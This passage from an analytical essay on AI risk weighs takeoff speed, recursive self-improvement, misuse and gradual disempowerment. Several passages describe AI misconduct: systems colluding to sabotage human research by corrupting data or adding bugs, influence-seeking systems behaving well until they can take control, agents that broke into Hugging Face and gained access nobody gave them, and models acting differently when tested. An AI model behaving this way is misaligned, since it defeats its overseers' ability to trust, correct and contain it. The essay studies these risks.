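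Deliberate slowdowns could now spoil this test. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Slower progress in 2027 could therefore reflect the company's decisions. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. If so, outsiders would also find it hard to correct for the delay when measuring progress.

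The index needs to be paired with a measure that doesn't depend on easily checked tasks. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and proposed it as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If perplexity improved at the old rate while benchmark scores rose much faster than before, better training on checkable tasks would be a more likely explanation than faster research in general. OpenAI's reported success rates on real research tasks are also a useful check, because they include work that is hard to grade automatically.

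Comparing companies would help identify the cause. If developers that use little AI in their research had sped up as much as Anthropic, a shared cause such as reinforcement learning would be more likely. Independent researchers could also read the evidence Anthropic redacted. If they found that it fitted other causes equally well, this would undercut the 80% figure without casting doubt on the measured acceleration.

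An experiment would provide even better evidence. Anthropic could use its 14-day wait to give each new model to randomly chosen research teams first, then compare their gains in training efficiency with those of the other teams. If the teams with the new model did no better, that would be strong evidence against the claim that better models speed up the search for better models. However, two weeks is probably too short to see the full effect, and the measured difference would be smaller if teams shared their discoveries.

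## What risk remains if an assumption fails

The assumptions about agency and recursive self-improvement can fail separately, since even a perfect experiment on AI's contribution to research would not show whether the systems doing the research have goals of their own. Recursive self-improvement might occur in systems with no goal beyond their current task, systems with long-range goals might improve too slowly for an intelligence explosion, or both assumptions might be false. Some risk remains in every case, but the arguments for it depend on premises that the standard argument did not need.

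### If the loop runs on systems without goals

Even if AI systems lack the drive to improve themselves that Omohundro expected, a company can tell them to look for better training methods. It can then use the best methods to train the next model and give that model the same instruction. Drexler's collection of limited services could improve in the same way.

Salib doubts that a goal-directed system would be driven to improve itself. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib disagrees, arguing that an AI considering a more capable successor faces the same problem as people considering whether to build AI.

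He imagines developers rewarding a system for making paperclips, which it does by bending metal. Training might lead it to value bending for its own sake. If the system trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might find that casting paperclips from molten metal is more efficient, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but by the first system's standards it would be a failure and a competitor for metal. The first system could copy its reward function exactly but not the goal it had learned, because that goal would be spread across billions of parameters that it didn't know how to interpret.

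Salib argues that such a system's behaviour depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising the danger of a successor with different goals, improving itself, and aligning the improved version.

| Order of the abilities | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger, improving, aligning | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognising danger, aligning, improving | Waits until it can do both |
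| Improving, recognising danger, aligning | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor |
| Any order with aligning before recognising danger | Improves as soon as it can, without a pause |

Salib considers the order in the top row by far the most likely. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it. The orders in the bottom row look more dangerous, but most of them would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI, and in that case people could probably solve alignment too.

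One reply is that many improvements, such as faster chips or copies that delete themselves after finishing a task, pose little threat to a system's goals. Salib answers that if a system's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, even an exact copy would be a competitor. Posting as petersalib, he also argues that changing one's own code is as risky as building a successor, because a system whose goals had changed would not try to change them back. These answers are weaker against small improvements that a system can test one at a time.

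A system might also risk building a successor because the alternative is worse. If its developers are going to replace it next month anyway, a successor that shares some of its goals may serve those goals better than one that shares none. Even if 99 systems out of 100 refuse to build a successor, the remaining one may do it. Salib suggests that AI systems could cooperate to prevent this, perhaps by showing each other their code, and could even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. But systems that secretly sabotaged their developers' work would already be out of control.

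*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives Salib's worry some theoretical support. It concludes that an agent that optimises imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself, whereas gaps in its knowledge alone don't have this effect. If each modification preserved 95% of an agent's alignment with its original goals, about 36% would be left after twenty modifications. This gives a careful agent a reason not to modify itself, but a careless one might do so anyway and end up with goals that nobody chose.

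If AI systems have no goals of their own, Salib's argument that they would hold back from self-improvement doesn't apply, because they would lose nothing if a successor had different goals. He accepts that people might use systems unaware of their own situation to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger outside his argument. The absence of agency would therefore remove one source of risk, but also one possible limit on recursive self-improvement.

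Human supervision might not be an adequate safeguard either. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers a loop in which people only supply hardware and approve each step. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and asks whether the judge will ever go against it. Disagreeing would be even harder if a superhuman system were explaining why a more capable one was safe. A flawed safety test could then pass from one generation of models to the next without any system intending it. Whoever controlled the loop would also gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, which they might misuse.

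Conitzer also asks why developers would start a loop they considered dangerous. In his model, each of two developers gains 1 by starting its own loop, and each loop does expected damage r to both. If the damage from two loops adds up, a developer gains by starting whenever r is below 1, but both are worse off when both start than when neither does if r is above 0.5. They are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 0.5 and 1.

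The damage from such loops might not be additive, for example if either all of them or none of them would end in disaster. In that case, if r were 1.5, a developer's payoffs would be as follows.

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer starts | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Developer holds back | −1.5 | 0 |

A developer does better by starting if its rival starts, because the damage will happen anyway, and by holding back if its rival holds back. An agreement to hold back should be easier to keep here than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither developer could gain by breaking it. Conitzer compares the developers to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well light them too, but both would be better off with none. But the agreement could fail if the developers disagreed about the danger. A developer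 that put r at 0.4 would expect to gain by starting whatever the other did.

### If systems have goals but progress is gradual

Bostrom's version of the argument depends on one project getting far ahead of the others. In *Superintelligence*, he called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Without that lead, a system that tried to take over would face companies, governments and other AI systems with similar technology. Bostrom thought a decisive lead was much more likely in a fast takeoff. If the leading project is a few months ahead and the takeoff lasts days, it can finish before the next project has begun. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

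The advantage a lead gives depends on the speed of progress. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a project that is seven months ahead has software about 2.2 times as efficient as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month for the leader, the same seven-month lead could make its software up to 128 times as efficient as its rival's. A slower takeoff therefore weakens the case for a decisive lead, even if the gap in months stays the same.

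The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this issue on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. They disagreed mainly about whether growth would happen in one place, although people often remember the debate as being about speed. Hanson also thought growth could be fast, and that machine intelligence might make the world economy double in weeks or months. Yudkowsky thought a single project could find a few deep insights and then improve its system with little outside help. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet people have gained vastly more power. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, which projects would buy from each other or copy. He attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which lets people build on what others have learned.

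Current AI gives each of them some support. A few general methods have produced systems that can do a very wide range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But training these systems took a large part of humanity's written text and a great deal of money, and several companies have reached similar capabilities within months of each other. In late 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

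These short lags are evidence against a decisive lead for now. But they are measured between released models, and a company that kept its best systems for internal research could be further ahead than its products suggest. This possibility matters more given METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, because a lead of the same number of months may now mean a larger gap in capability.

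A lead in intelligence also has to become control over something. In simulations by Luuk, agents search for useful discoveries by testing ideas, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the best idea instead of choosing at random. An agent that picks the best idea 90% of the time can't make discoveries more than nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, because each test takes both of them equally long. In a digital setting, requiring authorisation for some steps reduced the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But the ninefold limit assumes that intelligence doesn't improve the tests themselves, and a superintelligent system might well find quicker ones.

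Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued for a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky expects, argues that people could lose control even if no single system has a decisive lead. In 2018, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. That would still be far faster than any growth in history, so even gradual progress could leave people little time to adapt.

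In one of the two scenarios in Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force can train a system to reduce reported crime much more easily than to make people safer, and the system may lower the figure by discouraging people from reporting crimes. At first people notice such problems and correct the measure. As systems become more capable and their work harder to follow, the measures keep improving while what people care about gets worse. Eventually people can no longer understand the problem well enough to fix it.

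In the other scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence, because such systems behave well as a way to gain it. They do useful work for years, and society comes to depend on them. Then a war, natural disaster or other shock causes a few systems to fail, those failures lead to more, and people can't regain control, even if no single system could overpower the world by itself.

The influence-seeking account depends on all the premises about agency, while the measurement account requires only that systems pursue the targets people set. Instead of a decisive lead, both assume that many systems will go wrong in similar ways. This is plausible if a few models do most of the work, since copies of a model share its faults. It is less plausible if many developers use different methods, because systems with conflicting goals would have less reason to help each other and people could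 use some of them to check the rest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated on a large scale, but they all came from one developer.

Gradual progress would also let people learn from failures, but that helps little if companies and governments notice the harm and are still unwilling to give up the benefits. If people repeatedly withdrew profitable systems because of harms that the usual measures had missed, that would be good evidence against Christiano's account.

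### If neither assumption holds

Even if AI systems have no goals of their own and never speed up their own development very much, people could still use them to do great harm. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues, who normally used AI to search for medicines, reported that they had set their system to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents. The researchers supplied the purpose, and the system worked without a plan or any understanding of what the molecules were for. The researchers never made any of the molecules.

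An argument from misuse needs its own premises: some people want to cause mass harm, AI removes an obstacle that now stops them, and defences fail to keep up. If the hardest step is getting materials or working safely in a laboratory, better designs may not help an attacker much. A conclusion about extinction also requires a reason to think that no group of people would survive and recover. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human populations are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster need not kill everyone.

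A small group might instead use AI to seize power. Rulers have needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did this work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a coup would need far fewer people. This danger would increase as systems became more reliably obedient, so building AI with no goals of its own would not remove it.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose power even if nobody tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and government.

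1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more kinds of work, including making decisions.
2. Companies and governments that go on relying on people fall behind their competitors, so they too replace people with AI.
3. Institutions then need people less, and have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses of influence in one area lead to losses in others.
5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

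The third and most distinctive step concerns the influence people have because institutions can't function without them, in addition to the control they exercise openly by voting and choosing what to buy. For example, a government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to educate them and avoid provoking a general strike. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the work, that reason would be weaker even if elections continued.

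*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this could happen in each area. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient bureaucracy that leaves little room for democratic participation. *Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), the conference version of the paper, adds that these changes can reinforce each other, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural changes affect how people vote and spend.

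The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or AI systems with long-range goals, but it does assume that AI will become a good substitute for people in nearly all important work, since people who remain necessary keep some bargaining power. It also assumes that competition will keep rewarding those who replace people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this pressure in an arms race, where a government that declined to use better AI systems might look irresponsible, and military operations could become too complex for people to oversee.

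The premise that people can't reverse the process is the hardest to support. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions isn't the same as permanently losing power, because people may keep the final say, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Jedlička objects that the account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who expect to lose their influence can strike, protest, pass laws or refuse to use AI. They may act before the danger arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

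This weakens the claim that the process will continue on its own, but it doesn't show that resistance will succeed. Strikes are less effective once employers no longer need the strikers. A slower transition would give people more time to act while they still had bargaining power.

There is little direct evidence so far. In a series of randomised trials, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that help from AI made people less persistent and worse at working without it. This may be an early sign of dependence, but people can lose a skill without losing political influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with language models, such as a user forming a distorted picture of reality by relying on a model. It distinguishes this from the more permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and predicts that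 people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly with autonomous agents. Better evidence would come from institutions where AI had replaced most of the people. If such an institution still responded to the public as well as before, the third step would be in doubt.

### The case for ordinary remedies

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that society can handle these risks by ordinary means. They accept that AI may eventually change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. Once a better model exists, companies still have to build useful products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

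Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A capable system can do only what its surroundings allow, so people can limit its permissions, monitor it, audit it and build in ways to stop it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They doubt that a system would receive control over anything important before it had proved reliable in less important settings.

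"AI as Normal Technology" proposes putting most defences against misuse outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the user plans to advertise a product or steal passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. The paper opposes keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of control. It favours measures that make society more resilient whatever form the threat takes. It treats inequality and concentrated power as serious problems, and argues that these too call for ordinary politics.

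These proposals would be useful even if their forecast were wrong, but how well they worked would depend partly on whether it was right. Ordinary controls usually improve after accidents, so they are least suited to irreversible harms. A system that recognises when people are testing it might also prove reliable in minor settings and behave differently later. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the incident calls for better containment, which is the kind of measure they recommend, but it also shows that a leading company had failed to apply such measures well enough.

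The historical evidence on speed is also mixed. In the Noahpinion essay, Noah Smith cites studies of electrification and computerised machinery that found rapid gains in productivity once a technology became worth adopting in a particular place. A technology can take decades to spread through the whole economy and still transform each industry quickly. People in a changing industry may then have much less time to adapt than the average pace across the economy suggests.

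### How much depends on an explosion

Smith argues that people spend too much time debating whether an intelligence explosion will happen. If AI can trigger one by reaching some level of capability, slowing progress by half would only delay it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and that a halt is impossible. If no explosion comes, he argues, steady progress will still make AI better than people in most areas within fairly few years. He notes that, without anything people call an explosion, AI went in about three years from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had solved.

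He is right that much of the risk doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but he probably undervalues a delay. A few more years could be enough to develop better tests for hidden goals or to negotiate an agreement between developers. Smith expects an explosion to outpace alignment research immediately, which is a reason to do as much of that research as possible beforehand.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more sceptical starting point. He considers the predictions that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Each combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams sympathises with sceptics, among whom he counts Narayanan, but thinks their best arguments show at most that the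 changes will be slower and less extreme than predicted. He adds that sceptics have often been wrong about capabilities. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

The gradual disempowerment argument depends most on the direction of change, because it requires AI to replace people but not to do so quickly. If sceptics are right only about speed, the fast-takeoff argument still fails, and any argument that depends on institutions reacting too slowly is weaker. Williams concludes that sceptics must allow that they might be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

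The table lists the risk that remains if each assumption fails and the evidence that would count against that risk. Misuse and gradual disempowerment have separate rows because evidence against one would do little to weaken the case for the other.

| Case | Risk that remains | What would defeat the argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop runs, but systems have no goals of their own | Faults spread faster than people can find them, or a few people control an overwhelming advantage | Evidence that the loop soon fades, that checks keep pace with automated research, or that outsiders can hold its controllers to account |
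| Systems have goals, but progress is gradual | Many systems seek influence, or pursue poor measures, until people can't correct them | Systems turning down realistic chances to gain power, faults that differ between developers, or people withdrawing profitable systems that do hidden harm |
| Neither holds: misuse | People use AI for mass harm or to seize power | Evidence that AI doesn't remove the main obstacles, or that defences improve faster than attacks |
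| Neither holds: gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people, who permanently lose influence | People remaining hard to replace, institutions serving people they don't need, or people taking back authority they had given to AI |
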